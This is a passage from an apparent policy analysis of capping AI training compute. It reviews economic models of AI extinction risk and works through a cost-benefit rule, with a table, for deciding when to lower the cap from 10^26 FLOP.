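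Longer lives matter far more than wealth once γ is 2 or above, because the benefit a person can get from extra consumption is limited. This is the most important result for a cap, because in these models caution is warranted if better AI mainly makes people richer, but very large risks are worth taking if it lets them live much longer.

Jones, like Bostrom in his simplest model, compares having the technology with never having it. He notes that it may be best to wait while safety research lowers the risk. Tom Houlden's *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’* adds growth from other sources and the option of a pause. Houlden later found an error in the code for the pause results, and the corrected version favours a pause in some cases where the original did not.

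Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, uses the $10 million value that American agencies typically place on a life. Avoiding a 1 per cent risk of death is then worth $100,000 a person, more than a year's GDP per head. If the risk of extinction is 1 per cent and spending could remove half of it, Jones's baseline estimate of optimal spending is 15.8 per cent of GDP a year for a decade. This estimate places no value on future generations. Shulman and Thornley, in *Longtermism’s Limited Role*, likewise argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already justifies much more spending against catastrophes.

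Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) links a model of how compute and algorithms produce better AI to a model of which work AI can automate, and feeds the result into a model of economic growth and investment. Users can change the assumptions and try out policies in an online version. They could compare growth with and without a limit on compute, but they would have to assume how much compute it takes to automate each share of the economy, which is about as uncertain as the onset compute.

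### When to lower the cap

The decision rule is simple to state. Negotiators should lower the cap by another step as long as

Δp × L > ΔV

where Δp is the fall in the probability of catastrophe from that step, L is the cost of the catastrophe and ΔV is the value forgone.

Take the step from 10^26 to 10^25 FLOP in the United States, with existing models still in use. The assumptions are:

- A cap of 10^26 costs nothing, as Kaplan's account suggests, and the lower cap delays better AI by 1.3 years.
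- GDP is $85,000 a person and grows 2 per cent a year without better AI. Losses count for ten years, without discounting.
- The catastrophe kills everyone, and each life is worth $10 million.
- Where better AI also improves medicine, it cuts yearly mortality from 1 to 0.5 per cent, so the delay costs the lives of 0.65 per cent of the population.

| What better AI would bring | Value forgone per person | Fall in risk needed to justify the step |
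|---|---|---|
| 1 point of extra growth a year | $12,000 | 0.12 points |
| 1 point of extra growth, and mortality halved | $77,000 | 0.77 points |
| 8 points of extra growth a year | $139,000 | 1.39 points |
| 8 points of extra growth, and mortality halved | $204,000 | 2.04 points |

Cutting the cap to 10^24 would raise the loss from growth alone to about $23,000 in the first case and $252,000 in the third.

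Suppose the chance of catastrophe when dangerous AI arrives is 10 per cent, which is towards the upper end of the median answers in a survey of AI researchers that Jones cites. If each extra year of safety work cuts that chance by a tenth, 1.3 extra years lower it by 1.3 points, from 10 to 8.7 per cent. The step is then worthwhile in the first two cases but not in the last two.

Whether the step is worthwhile depends on how much a year of safety work reduces the risk. If a year cuts it by 3 per cent instead of 10, the step lowers the risk by 0.4 percentage points and is justified only if AI brings modest growth and no medical gains. If a year cuts it by 30 per cent, the step lowers the risk by 3.7 points and is worthwhile in every case. Nobody has measured this rate. If rivals secretly broke the cap, it would also provide less time than assumed here, while the countries that complied would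 still give up the same benefits.

The evidence about present revenue barely matters here. If Americans alone lost an amount equal to Anthropic's whole run rate for 1.3 years, each would lose about $310, which a fall in risk of 0.003 points would justify. Based on the price premium for Anthropic's models, banning existing models above 10^25 FLOP would add $120 to $220 per person, or perhaps $2,000 if the true loss across all companies and users were ten times as high. Governments would probably find such a ban much harder to pass than one would expect from these figures, because people object more to losing something they use than to going without something they have never had.

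The same rule can favour an even lower cap. With the middle assumption about safety work and a required fall of 0.77 points for each step, negotiators would cut the cap four times, to 10^22 FLOP, and a fifth cut would not be worthwhile. Enforcement problems would probably stop them from lowering the cap further before economic cost did.

### Why a cheap cap protects for less time

As methods improve, a low cap holds back useful models less, but it also leaves a smaller safety margin. If methods improve sixfold a year, each tenfold cut in the cap delays both useful and dangerous models by 1.3 years. The two delays are equal at any other rate of progress too, so the rate matters little when deciding whether to make a single tenfold cut, though it still determines how many cuts it takes to gain a given amount of time.

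This weakens two common arguments about a low cap. Supporters cannot promise that it will delay dangerous AI for long if they also promise that AI will soon be as good as it would have been without the cap. Opponents who say better methods will soon make the cap useless cannot easily claim that it will also hold back medicine for decades.

Some methods work better in large runs, so a low cap has slightly greater drawbacks but also gives slightly more protection. In one of Davidson's invented examples, a mixture of experts reduces the compute needed by a factor of 1.1 at 10^20 FLOP and a factor of 4 at 10^25. Interpolating linearly between those points on logarithmic scales gives a factor of about 3.1 at 10^24.

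Lowering the cap as fast as methods improve would keep the margin constant, but it would also hold every new general model at the same level of ability, so the lost benefits would grow each year. Governments can reduce that loss without giving up margin only where useful abilities don't come with dangerous ones, as with narrow medical models or wider use of existing models.
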